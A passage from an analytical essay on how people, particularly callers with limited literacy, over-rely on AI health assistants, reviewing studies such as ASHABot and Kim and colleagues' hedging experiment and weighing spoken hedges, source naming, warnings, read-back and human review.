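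Bickmore and colleagues attribute 20 of the 44 cases to the user alone, which understates the software's role. A pharmacist would respond to a question about ginseng by asking what else the person was taking, whereas an assistant that never asks relies on the patient to know which facts matter.

Most of the answers were not wrong, so scoring each one separately would have missed most of this harm. An assistant can have a low error rate and still lead people to dangerous decisions.

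The experiment could not show whether the assistants made people's decisions worse, because no participant worked on the problems without one. The ratings also assumed the worst outcome, and the researchers had deliberately written problems that were too hard for the software. The participants were better placed than most callers to a rural health line. All were native English speakers, because in a pilot the assistants had failed to understand almost all non-native speakers, and 96% had adequate health literacy on a test of reading medical words.

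Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford found a similar gap with language models. In a randomised trial reported in 2025, 1,298 people in the United Kingdom worked through medical scenarios. Some typed questions to a language model, and others used whatever source they would normally use at home. When the models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than the comparison group. Many left out important details, and some did not adopt correct suggestions from the model.

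These people could scroll back through the conversation, which a caller cannot do. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but testing the model alone would not show whether people's decisions had improved.

### ASHABot

Of these services, ASHABot is the most similar to the kind of assistant the mother in Bihar calls, though its users were health workers. ASHAs in Rajasthan could send it questions in Hindi on WhatsApp, by voice or text, and read the answers or play them aloud. GPT-4 composed the answers from documents that doctors had approved. If the documents did not cover a question, ASHABot replied that it had no answer and passed the question to nurse-midwives.

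Field workers first tested ASHABot with 374 questions. They judged 290 answers accurate, though 17 of these were incomplete. ASHABot replied that it did not know the answer to another 75 questions. The field workers judged the remaining nine answers inaccurate, and three of these errors came from inconsistencies in the government's documents, such as different doses.

Ramjee and colleagues gave ASHABot to 20 ASHAs for three and a half months and interviewed the 18 who used it most. The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, of which they recorded 470 as audio and typed 251. They sent the rest by tapping follow-up questions that ASHABot suggested. The nurse-midwives were too busy to be a reliable backup. They agreed on answers to only 19 of the 264 clinical questions that ASHABot could not answer, and took more than two days on average.

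At first, ASHAs tested the chatbot with questions they could already answer, and some checked its replies against handbooks or with a nurse-midwife. They found the answers correct and gradually checked less, even though they had been told in training that the chatbot could be wrong. By the time of the interviews, ASHAs said they would be more inclined to believe the chatbot than their nurse-midwife if the two disagreed.

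Checking less may have been reasonable, since the chatbot was usually right and some nurse-midwives had made mistakes. But the ASHAs seem to have noticed very few of its errors. If it was wrong as often as in the pilot, about 40 of its roughly 1,350 answers to clinical questions contained a mistake. Only one ASHA told the interviewers about answers that conflicted with what she knew, and both of the answers she rejected were correct. The interviews took place before the study ended, and the pilot's error rate may not have held, so the number of missed errors could be much lower.

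ASHABot also asked users whether an answer had been helpful, and 95.7% of the replies were yes. These ratings are a weak measure of safety, because someone who cannot tell that an answer is wrong may well find it helpful.

One ASHA told the researchers that in a chaotic clinic she had mixed up the vaccines for two babies, aged two and a half and three and a half months. The chatbot told her that the babies could have the missed vaccines the following month. Without that answer, she said, she would have visited their homes repeatedly to make sure they were all right. The answer eased her worry, but it also replaced the visits that would have revealed a problem if the advice had been wrong.

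ASHAs shared the chatbot's answers with other people. One played a reply about protecting newborns from heat to 16 or 17 colleagues. She also showed two women the chatbot's explanation that a contraceptive injection does not cause infertility. False rumours had put the women off the injection, and both came for it the next morning. The sharing helped them, but a wrong answer could have spread in the same way.

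ASHABot's name on WhatsApp included the word *saheli* (female friend), and its welcome messages stressed its links with the state health ministry. One ASHA said she trusted it because "whatever the government says is correct". In the mock-ups that Wadhwa and colleagues tested, the health department's formal voice made ASHAs check more carefully. The difference may be that ASHABot had official backing but not the formal tone.

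Speech recognition errors made some ASHAs more cautious. When ASHABot could not answer a spoken question, it displayed its transcript, and ASHAs saw that it sometimes transcribed their words incorrectly. One who normally spoke her questions said she would rather ask her nurse-midwife which vaccine to give, in case the chatbot misunderstood. She could notice such errors because she could read the transcripts. Fifteen of the 18 women interviewed had finished twelve years of school.

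Ramjee and colleagues had no comparison group and did not plant errors, so they could not measure how many wrong answers ASHAs acted on. Wadhwa and colleagues planted errors, but only in mock-ups. Neither team observed what happened to patients after a wrong answer.

### Sending urgent questions to a person

Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, started its PROMPTS service by texting appointment reminders to pregnant women, who wrote back with questions. According to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), the service now receives about 15,000 questions a day in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi mixture of the two. Software flags about 7% of messages as possibly urgent and sends them straight to a nurse, who can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her.

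The nurse can ask about what the woman left out, and such questions would have prevented many of the harmful decisions in Bickmore and colleagues' experiment. The arrangement also means the user no longer decides alone whether to seek help. That matters in Kenya, where nearly a third of deaths from pregnancy and childbirth may involve delays in seeking care.

The 7% figure does not show how many urgent messages the software misses. If 750 of the 15,000 daily questions were urgent and the software caught nine in ten, it would send 675 to a nurse and treat the other 75 as routine. To estimate the real number, nurses would have to read a random sample of the messages the software did not flag. Jacaranda says its staff audit the answers, but NPR gives no results.

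Staffing is another limit on how many messages can be flagged. Seven per cent of 15,000 messages a day is about 1,050 for 18 nurses, who also monitor the rest of the service. Flagging more would catch more emergencies but make each woman wait longer.

NPR's examples of success, including a mother whose baby turned out to have jaundice, come from a policy expert at a health coalition that Jacaranda belongs to. They show that the service can work as intended, but not how often it does. In a spoken version, speech recognition could also miss the word that should trigger the alarm.

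### Good advice gained and errors followed

In its pilot, ASHABot gave 290 accurate answers and nine inaccurate ones, a ratio of about 32 to one. If users followed every answer, the service would do more harm than good only if the average inaccurate answer did more than about 32 times as much harm as the average accurate answer did good.

That calculation assumes that users would have had no good advice otherwise. ASHAs often asked ASHABot to confirm things they already knew. If nine in ten of the accurate answers changed nothing, only 29 helped, and the ratio falls to about three to one. For a woman who has nobody to ask, most of the accurate answers could be new, and the ratio stays close to 32 to one. An assistant with the same error rate can therefore be much more valuable to her than to a trained health worker, even if she is worse at spotting its mistakes.

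The evaluations offer little help in choosing between these figures. Ramjee and colleagues asked ASHAs how they had found answers before, but did not record what each would have done without the chatbot. The Kilkari trial had a comparison group, so its small effects on contraception are gains over whatever advice families already had. Accurate spoken advice mostly changed little in that trial, which suggests that a few wrong messages might also have done little harm. But a mother who asks about a sick child wants an instruction, and may be much more likely to act on it than a family that gets an unrequested call about breastfeeding.

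### Counting what callers do with wrong answers

Viamo, a company that runs phone information services in Africa and Asia, has a line where a language model answers callers aloud. A service like this could be a good place to measure over-reliance among people who do not read, because it can record every answer. Clinicians could mark a sample of the recordings as right or wrong, and researchers could phone the callers a day later to ask what they had done. Before answering, the assistant could also ask callers what they planned to do.

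The trial would have to be large to show whether callers who cannot read follow more wrong answers than callers who can. If the true rates were 55% for callers who cannot read and 40% for those who can, researchers would need about 170 wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 3% of answers were wrong, as in ASHABot's pilot, that would take about 5,700 callers in each group, or in total more than twice as many women as the Kilkari trial enrolled. If 15% were wrong, about 1,100 in each group would be enough, so the question is easiest to study in languages where the service gives the most wrong answers.

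A clinician who heard the assistant tell a mother to give a dangerous dose would be ethically obliged to phone her at once, so the researchers would not learn whether she would have given it. They could observe people acting only on minor errors, or on serious ones that the clinicians found too late to intervene.

Researchers can use staged problems, like those of Bickmore and colleagues, in which nobody is ill. For people with limited literacy, they would have to read the problems aloud in the participants' own language and include right, wrong and incomplete answers. They would also need a comparison group that could ask a relative or neighbour instead of the assistant.

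## Speaking uncertainty aloud

An assistant could protect callers from some of its wrong answers by warning them which answers are likely to be wrong. In experiments with written answers, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" led people to follow fewer wrong answers. On a phone line, a warning can be lost when it is translated, when it is spoken, or when the caller interprets it. A warning also does harm when it discourages a caller from following a right answer.

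### Doubt in words and in the voice

Speech can convey doubt through words such as "maybe" or "I think" and through pace, pitch and pauses. Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, played people recordings of others answering general-knowledge questions and asked whether each speaker seemed to know the answer. Listeners were less convinced by answers that had rising pitch or came after a long delay. Brennan and Williams then edited the pauses in the recordings, and the same answers sounded surer after one second than after five. An "um" or "uh" made an answer sound less sure than a silent pause did. When speakers had failed to answer, a longer pause had the opposite effect, making listeners think the speaker was more likely to know the answer.

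In *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) tested which vocal features make a speaker sound certain. They used invented words, so that meaning could not influence listeners, and randomly varied the pitch, loudness and speed of each. Twenty French speakers each heard 880 pairs and chose the version that sounded more certain. Voices sounded doubtful when the pitch rose, the syllables began softly and the speech was slow. In later experiments the pattern did not depend on listeners' native language, so a Maithili speaker might well recognise it too.

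In a separate session a week earlier or later, the same listeners chose which voice sounded more dishonest, and their choices followed nearly the same pattern. A voice assistant that sounds doubtful could therefore sound as if it were lying. Whether listeners hear doubt or dishonesty seems to depend on what they believe about the speaker. They consistently heard doubt when told that the speakers had been answering questions of varying difficulty, but disagreed about who was lying when told that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. A caller who suspects that a service wants to sell her something may interpret a hesitant voice differently from a caller who thinks of the service as a doctor.

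Speech synthesis software often receives only the text, with no instruction about how certain to sound. It may read "he may need a hospital" as smoothly as "he needs a hospital". Goupil and colleagues note that listeners can hear a voice meant to be neutral as certain, so the voice could sound confident even when the words express doubt.

A caller used to human conversation may hear a four-second gap before an assistant's answer as hesitation. The gap depends on the connection and on how long each program takes, and has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

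Even between people, how certain a speaker sounds is an unreliable guide to how certain they are. In *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011) asked speakers how certain they were and a panel of listeners how certain the speakers sounded, and the answers often did not match.

### From an estimate to a decision

For a spoken warning to protect a caller, the assistant has to estimate accurately how likely its answer is to be right and express that estimate in words or tone. The caller then has to understand the warning and act differently because of it.

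The simplest estimate of confidence uses the probability that the language model assigned to its own words. But that measures how likely the wording is, and a common misconception can score high. It also doesn't account for errors in earlier steps, such as speech recognition and translation. If speech recognition turned a farmer's "wheat" into "village", the model could be rightly confident in its answer to the wrong question. Suppose recognition preserves the meaning of 85% of questions, translation preserves 95% of those, and the model answers 95% of the remainder correctly. Only about 77% of the original questions would be answered correctly, even though the model's 95% confidence was accurate for the text it received.

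A confidence estimate is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers given 80% confidence are correct. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reviews research which found that language models were overconfident and that the doubt they expressed unprompted was a poor guide to their errors. Newer models may do better.

To be useful, confidence estimates must be not only well calibrated but also lower for wrong answers than for right ones. An assistant that is right 900 times in 1,000 could give every answer a confidence of 90% and be perfectly calibrated, but the caller would learn nothing about which 100 answers to distrust.

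### Finding words that callers understand

People broadly agree on how to rank English phrases for uncertainty from least to most confident. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned numbers to 14 such phrases, and the average number rose as the wording became more confident.

Small changes in wording can have large effects on what people do. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced with different words.

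| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Only about 25 people judged each phrase, so one person accounts for four percentage points. But the gap between the judgments of "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" shows how much could change if a translator picked the nearest equivalent in Maithili. Translation software that used one word for both "possibly" and "probably" would lose a distinction in the model's original answer.

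Goupil and colleagues point out that speakers can also signal how sure they are by indicating where their knowledge comes from. In some languages, the verb form shows whether the speaker saw something or only heard about it. A translator has to choose one of these forms even if the English sentence doesn't indicate which is correct, and the choice could make a guess sound like an eyewitness report.

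Percentages would avoid vague words, but people usually learn them at school, so "I am 70% sure" may mean little to a woman who left school at age eight. Health communicators often recommend counts of cases instead, such as "out of ten answers like this one, about seven are right". She could follow that more easily, but she would still have to decide what it means for her child tonight.

The effect of expressing doubt also depends on the advice that follows. "I'm not sure, but he can stay at home" should make the mother more careful, whereas "I'm not sure, but he should go to hospital" might persuade her to wait. An assistant should therefore word the same 70% estimate differently depending on which mistake would be worse.

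### "I'm not sure, but" in written answers

The most informative test of hedging is an experiment that Kim and colleagues ran in September 2023. They asked 404 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer unaided. All participants could search the web, and some also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of them were wrong.

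One group saw only plain answers. For two other groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal form ("It's unclear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the search engine less often than those who saw only plain answers (74.8% against 80.9%) and got more questions right (72.8% against 63.9%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. People who saw no AI answers got the most questions right (74.2%), though the AI in this comparison was wrong half the time. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones.

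| Group and type of answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only plain answers | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

"Followed" here means the person gave the same answer as the search engine. People without AI answers gave the search engine's wrong answer 35.3% of the time, so some of the agreement would have happened anyway.

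The hedge improved people's answers even though it contained no information, probably because it prompted some of them to check. In the first-person group, 34% said they had searched the web when an answer was hedged, compared with 23% when it was plain. People who check a right answer will usually keep it, while those who check a wrong one sometimes find the mistake. That would explain why people did only 3 points worse with the hedge when the assistant was right, but 8 points better when it was wrong.

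The first-person group also did nearly as well on plain answers (73.6% correct) as on hedged ones (75.7%), although these figures come from separate statistical models and are only roughly comparable with those for the other groups. Seeing a few hedges may have made people more careful throughout. If so, a service might not need to hedge every doubtful answer to make callers more alert.

First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant called it "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it". A caller who felt that way about a health line might stop phoning and so miss its correct answers.

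In *Relying on the Unreliable*, the phrase "I'm not sure, maybe it's" reduced reliance to 4%. Almost the same words had a far smaller effect in Kim and colleagues' study, where people still agreed with 73% of the first-person hedged answers. Those answers continued with a full explanation and links, which may have outweighed the opening phrase. A spoken answer that begins with doubt and then gives forty seconds of fluent detail could have the same problem.

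A hedge could mark only the doubtful part of an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment with written medical answers, some participants used uncertainty markers on individual words as an "attention guide" to what they should verify. Others complained that they did not understand how the system had determined its certainty, and some trusted the AI regardless. A voice assistant could pause before a doubtful word or say it slowly, but the listener would have to notice the cue while listening.

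### When people hear the hedge

In *From Delays to Densities* (2024), Stokes, Sanker and colleagues varied how doubtful a spoken weather forecast seemed by adding words such as "might" and "could potentially", slowing the synthetic voice on numbers and hedges, and giving it the rising pitch of a question. People made the most rational decisions with text or a chart. They trusted speech most, though it sometimes led them to take more risks.

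In a follow-up, *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024), 218 American adults decided on each of 12 evenings whether to spend $1,000 of an imaginary budget on salting the roads. If they did not salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they lost $3,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. Some read a hedged forecast, and others heard the same words in a voice that slowed to 65% of its normal speed on the words expressing doubt.

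Listeners made fewer rational decisions than readers and took more risks. They were also more confident in their decisions, averaging 85.5 on a scale from 50 to 100, compared with 82.4 for readers. Slowing the voice on the hedges was therefore not enough to make listeners as cautious as readers. Every forecast was hedged, so the experiment can't show whether listeners would have taken even more risks without the hedges. The team had earlier found that people trust speech more, but did not find this again, perhaps because this time everyone also saw a chart without its scale.

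Most listeners (69%) typically played the forecast only once, although they could replay it for free, and only 12 people wrote the numbers down. The mother would have to ask for a repeat and wait for it.

People often worry that hedges make a speaker sound incompetent, but the evidence is mixed. Stokes and colleagues cite older research in which hedge words made arguments seem weaker and their authors less credible. They also cite a study in which people found reports of medical research more trustworthy with hedges, and others in which moderate confidence was more persuasive than either extreme. The effect seems to depend largely on how much certainty people think is reasonable. A caller might accept doubt about the cause of a fever but lose faith in a service that sounded unsure about the dose of paracetamol.

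In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025), Irish adults played a picture-naming game with a synthetic voice that either spoke fluently or began with "uh" or "um". Participants rated the voice's competence and dependability before and after the game. The fluent voice's rating fell, while the hesitant voice's stayed about the same. The fluent voice may have raised expectations that a simple game could not meet. The researchers analysed only 56 people, and the voice hesitated regardless of how easy the picture was, so listeners could not learn anything from its hesitations.

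Some researchers have suggested adding "um" to synthetic speech to make it more natural and engaging. This is a risk for real services that use "um" to signal uncertainty. If an assistant says "um" for style before a correct answer about vaccination dates, callers have no reason to take the next "um" as a warning.

### Playing back a doubtful question

Speech can also warn callers that the software may have misheard them. In a study by Nowrin and Vertanen (2025), *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, 48 native English speakers each read 40 sentences aloud. Google's software transcribed each sentence, getting about 15% of the words wrong overall, and a synthetic voice read the transcript back once. Participants then said whether it matched the original, which they could see on the screen.

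| How the voice read the transcript back | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% |
| Always slow | 76% |
| Slow only when the recogniser's confidence was low | 85% |
| Beep first when the recogniser's confidence was low | 79% |

Slowing only the doubtful transcripts worked significantly better than slowing all of them. It also did better than an ordinary read-back at normal speed, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.1), so it is too early to say that the signal helps. It added only a third of a second to the 4.5 seconds that people took to listen and respond.

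Participants found it harder to locate errors than to suspect them. Across all conditions, they located 62% of missing words, 49% of wrong words and only 2% of added words. Yet 94% agreed that errors were easy to identify at normal speed. The "not" lost from "he is not drinking" is a missing word, so a mother who heard her question read back would have a fair chance of catching the error, but she could well miss it.

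This kind of check suits a caller who does not read, because she knows what she asked and needs no written text to compare. But she would have to remember her own words, which the participants did not have to do. The signal would also be least useful in languages the service transcribes poorly, where she needs it most. If a quarter of Maithili words are transcribed wrongly, nearly every long question contains an error, and a service that slowed down for each doubtful transcript would slow down for almost all of them. That is close to the "always slow" condition, which did worst. In such a language, the signal might work better if the service used it only for words that change the advice, such as "not", a number or the name of a medicine.

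### Warnings about AI in general

A service can also warn callers about AI as a whole, as many chatbots do with a line such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared that line with sets of cards, which some of its 500 American participants saw. Each card described one risk of language models, with an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Some sets covered general risks, and others covered risks specific to health. All participants then saw the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

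The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. Explaining how language models produce errors made no clear difference. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI (3.85 with the cards, 3.97 without). Many participants wrote that they would verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

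People who knew least about AI started with the most trust, and their trust fell the most. Only those who knew more became more confident in deciding when to use AI. Zhou and colleagues ran at least ten such comparisons, and the trust result (p = 0.033) would not remain significant after correcting for that many. The confidence result (p = 0.001) would, and it suggests that a general warning could leave a first-time caller more suspicious but no better at deciding when her suspicion is justified.

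The study measured attitudes and did not test whether people rejected wrong answers or kept right ones. The cards would also take minutes to read aloud, and a mother phoning about a sick child will not wait through them. A service could instead share a short example of a real mistake in a radio broadcast or at a community meeting, before anyone needs to call.

### What a hedge is worth

None of these experiments set out to include people with limited literacy. Nearly all took place online, and most required people to read questions, sentences or cards on a screen. Of the 218 people in *Voicing Uncertainty*, two had not finished high school. We don't know how callers who cannot read would respond to a spoken hedge, so any calculation must rest on an assumption.

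In the earlier example, an assistant gave 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and listeners followed 80% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. Suppose they follow 40% of hedged answers, right or wrong. If the assistant hedges 200 answers, 60 of them wrong, listeners follow 9 fewer wrong answers and 56 fewer right ones. If it estimates its uncertainty better and hedges only 100 answers, 60 of them wrong, they still follow 9 fewer wrong answers but only 16 fewer right ones. If it hedges 200 answers at random, they follow 3 fewer wrong answers and 72 fewer right ones.

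The hedges are therefore worth using only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 6 times the benefit of a right one in the first case, 1.8 times in the second and 24 times in the third. The wording is the same in all three cases, and the difference comes entirely from how accurately the assistant identifies its wrong answers.

The assistant could also give no answer when its confidence is low. The table compares the three options, assuming a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good. Each score is the number of good decisions minus twice the number of bad ones.

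| What the assistant does with its doubtful answers | 140 right, 60 wrong | 40 right, 60 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| States them plainly | 112 good, 33 bad (+46) | 32 good, 33 bad (−34) |
| Hedges them | 56 good, 24 bad (+8) | 16 good, 24 bad (−32) |
| Withholds them | 0 good, 0 bad (0) | 0 good, 0 bad (0) |

Hedging is never the best option here, whatever the harm ratio. If callers follow hedged answers equally often whether the answers are right or wrong, hedging only reduces how many they follow. They are better off hearing a batch of answers plainly if it does more good than harm, and not hearing it if it does more harm than good.

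A hedge is worth speaking only if it makes callers treat right and wrong answers differently. Kim and colleagues' first-person hedge reduced agreement with right answers by 3 points and with wrong ones by about 8. Applied to the 200 hedged answers, those effects would avoid 5 bad decisions and lose 4 good ones, which is far better than avoiding 9 and losing 56. But their participants could search the web. The mother in Bihar would also need a way to check the answer, and time to do so before she gives the medicine.

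## Other ways to help listeners check

A voice assistant can help callers check an answer by naming its source, asking them a question, replaying the answer or transferring them to a person. Some of these checks happen on every call, but others, such as a key that replays the answer, work only if the caller uses them. Gaiser's 2026 dissertation on smart speakers, *Hearing is Believing?*, found that users rarely question the answers they hear. Gaiser thinks interactive verification functions might help, but warns that their effectiveness "depends on users actively engaging with these tools".

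Each check also makes the call longer. In Mankosi, where a week's airtime bought about four minutes of talk, an extra 24 seconds would use a tenth of that time. The times below are rough estimates for a voice speaking 150 words a minute.

| Design | What the caller might hear | Extra time | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken source | "This comes from the health department" | 3 seconds | She can't tell where the advice came from |
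| Warning | "Ask a health worker before you give this" | 4 seconds | She acts on a wrong answer without asking anyone |
| Read-back | "You asked about a boy who is not drinking" | 4 seconds | The software misheard her |
| Clarifying question | "How old is he?" | 5 to 10 seconds each | She left out something important |
| Replay | The same answer again | 20 to 40 seconds | She missed or forgot part of it |
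| Teach-back | "Tell me how much you will give him" | 15 to 30 seconds | She misunderstood it |
| Human review | The answer, once someone approves it | Often hours of waiting | The answer is wrong |
| Transfer | A nurse | Several minutes | The child needs urgent care |

### Naming the source aloud

Gaiser and Utz's listeners hardly seemed to notice when an answer had no source, and readers may not do much better. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Balog and colleagues (2024) showed online workers written answers with planted errors. The workers did not recognise the factual errors, and a missing or invalid source did not lower their confidence.

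Sources help most when people open them. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, cite research in which people who clicked on a language model's links made better decisions about when to rely on it, although few people clicked. In their own experiment, 57 people searched for health information with one of two text chatbots that differed in warmth and formality. The chatbot's style influenced how often people used the source pages, and its effect on checking depended on their health literacy. A style that gets educated users to check may not work for others, but the experiment was too small to settle this.

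*A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) suggests showing sources in companion apps and on built-in screens, but this works only if people look at them after asking aloud. The mother in Bihar could not read the sources. If the assistant names one aloud, she can take it only as an endorsement, and she has no way to tell whether it is genuine. A language model can attach the health department's name to advice the department never gave, so the software should name a source only when the answer comes from a document it has on file.

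Naming a source may make the assistant seem less competent. Degachi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Luce Lupetti and colleagues in which users were less likely to describe agents as competent if the agents referred to professionals at a local hospital. That might be a good result if the caller then contacted the hospital. "The nurse at your health centre can confirm this" gives the caller someone to ask, unlike the name of a government manual.

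### Spoken warnings

Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, tested a spoken warning with 32 adults, two-thirds of whom had a college degree. Each person read four questions about medicines to a simulated assistant, which a researcher secretly operated. The team chose problems that had led to potentially harmful advice in its 2018 study. After half the answers, the assistant told people not to act on the advice without first talking to a physician. People who heard this were much more likely to say they would contact a health professional first (p = 0.001).

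They only said what they would do. The mother might intend the same but find the clinic closed until morning. A service also can't put this warning on every answer. Bickmore and colleagues cite a review by Noyes, which found that people become annoyed by frequent spoken warnings and ignore them, especially after false alarms. Callers who obeyed every warning would travel to the clinic for every cold.

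General warnings about AI give listeners less guidance on what to do. Degachi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations did not change people's trust. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, but its general warning is 57 words long and would take about 23 seconds to say. One version also told people which side the AI had instructions to argue for. A health service cannot be that specific, because it does not know which of its answers are wrong.

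A voice assistant can tell listeners specifically what to check. Bickmore and colleagues cite research finding that frightening people mattered less than convincing them that the recommended action works and that they can do it. For example, the assistant could say, "Before you give this syrup, ask the shopkeeper how strong it is," which points to a common mistake and to someone who can catch it.

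A voice assistant's tone and pace might also matter, though both ideas still need testing. *Two Truths and a Lie* (2021), a study in which Alexa read out warnings about COVID-19 misinformation, proposes testing a "disappointed" voice at different volumes. *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* suggests slowing down on controversial points to give listeners time to think.

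### Asking the caller something first

In the same experiment, Bickmore and colleagues had the assistant repeat each question before answering it. It repeated the question correctly half of the time and otherwise gave a garbled version based on mistakes Siri had made. People who heard a correct version were more likely to say they would follow the advice.

This protects a caller when the software misrecognizes her question. It leaves her more exposed when the software recognizes the question but gives a wrong answer, because she has just had evidence that the assistant understood her. The effect is uncertain. The team reports a p-value of 0.04, but the test statistic (χ² = 3.1) corresponds to about 0.08 in an ordinary two-sided test.

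Clarifying questions seem to have a similar effect. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use a typed chatbot for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Each person worked through three scenarios with strict requirements. One of the chatbot's answers met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. Half the participants first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and the chatbot tailored its answers to their replies.

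| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| d′ | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Average time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, and hardly changed their ability to tell the two apart. People also felt that the chatbot understood them better, although their general trust in it did not change. They accepted 60% of wrong answers when the mistake was in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week and had said they would install it themselves got a self-installation plan that took two weeks.

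The mother could make the same mistake. If the assistant asks whether her son is vomiting and then explains how to give medicine to a vomiting child, the advice will seem made for him even if the dose is wrong.

But the experiment's questions were about preferences and had no effect on whether an answer met the requirements, whereas the main reason to ask questions in medicine is to get the answer right. Asking about a child's age or other medicines can turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the person in the 2018 experiment who asked about ginseng and Coumadin separately needed a question like that. If questions raise the share of wrong answers that people follow from 39% to 52%, they have to prevent more than a quarter of the wrong answers before callers follow fewer of them. Questions about age, weight and danger signs might well prevent that many, unlike questions that only make the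 conversation friendlier.

Callers also need to know what the assistant has understood so far. Bickmore and colleagues describe a study by Cho and Rader in which people asked a Google Home speaker for information. When it replied that it could not help, they had little information to help them form another question. A related but imperfect answer led to more follow-ups. If the assistant said, "I understood that he has a fever, but not for how long," the mother could correct any mistake.

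### Replay and teach-back

Replay helps a caller who missed a number, but many callers will not ask for it, as most listeners in *Voicing Uncertainty* did not, or will not know that they can, as most of mMitra's users did not. A service could repeat only the dose and the danger signs on every call, which would take about ten seconds instead of forty. If the caller rings back, the service should play the stored recording, since a newly composed answer might differ from the first.

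In teach-back, a method from clinics, a nurse asks patients to explain in their own words what they are going to do. It could catch mistakes like one in the Kilkari study, where a grandmother heard a warning against *ghutti* and then said the doctor had recommended it.

In *Ignorance is Bliss?*, Seymour and Such (2023) surveyed 1,314 users of voice assistants. People read explanations of how an assistant worked and then explained it back. Their explanations showed that they understood wake words (the words that make a device start listening) but not the risk that a malicious app might imitate a genuine one. Seymour and Such used the exercise to find gaps in understanding and did not test whether the exercise closed them.

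On a phone line, software would have to judge the caller's reply. If it misrecognizes a quarter of Maithili words, it may tell a mother who understood correctly that she is mistaken. The software could avoid some of these errors by asking only for the number of spoonfuls, which she could enter on the keypad.

A mother who accurately repeats a wrong dose will pass a repeat-back test, and hearing "that's right" may make her surer of it. The assistant could instead ask how much she gave her child last time. A large difference between that amount and the assistant's answer would be a reason for both her and the software to stop.

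### A less human voice

A more robotic voice adds no time to the call, but it may not make callers more careful. *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions* (Markus, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people preferred synthetic voices for practical tasks because they associated them with competence. Callers asking about a dose could therefore still find a robotic voice authoritative. The voice could also be harder to understand on a poor line.

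Changing the assistant's name and role may be a better option. Markus and colleagues summarise studies in which people trusted an assistant's recommendations more when it had a human name, and were more willing to give it sensitive information when it appeared as a health expert. Calling the assistant "doctor" might help a service learn more about the child's symptoms, but it might also make wrong answers more persuasive.

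### Having a person check the answer

Pezego, an app for farmers in Ghana, has a local extension officer check its advice before farmers receive it. A farmer submits a photograph and report of a pest, a language model drafts a recommendation, and the officer approves or edits it. In *Pezego-HITL*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 36 farmers who had used the app, and 34 agreed that knowing an officer had checked the advice made them trust it more.

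That extra trust is useful only if the officers catch enough errors. Suppose farmers follow 55 of an assistant's 100 wrong answers when nobody checks them, and 80% of wrong answers that carry an officer's approval. If the officer catches 20 of the errors, farmers follow 64 of the remaining 80, more than if nobody had checked. The check reduces the number of wrong answers farmers follow only if the officer catches at least 32.

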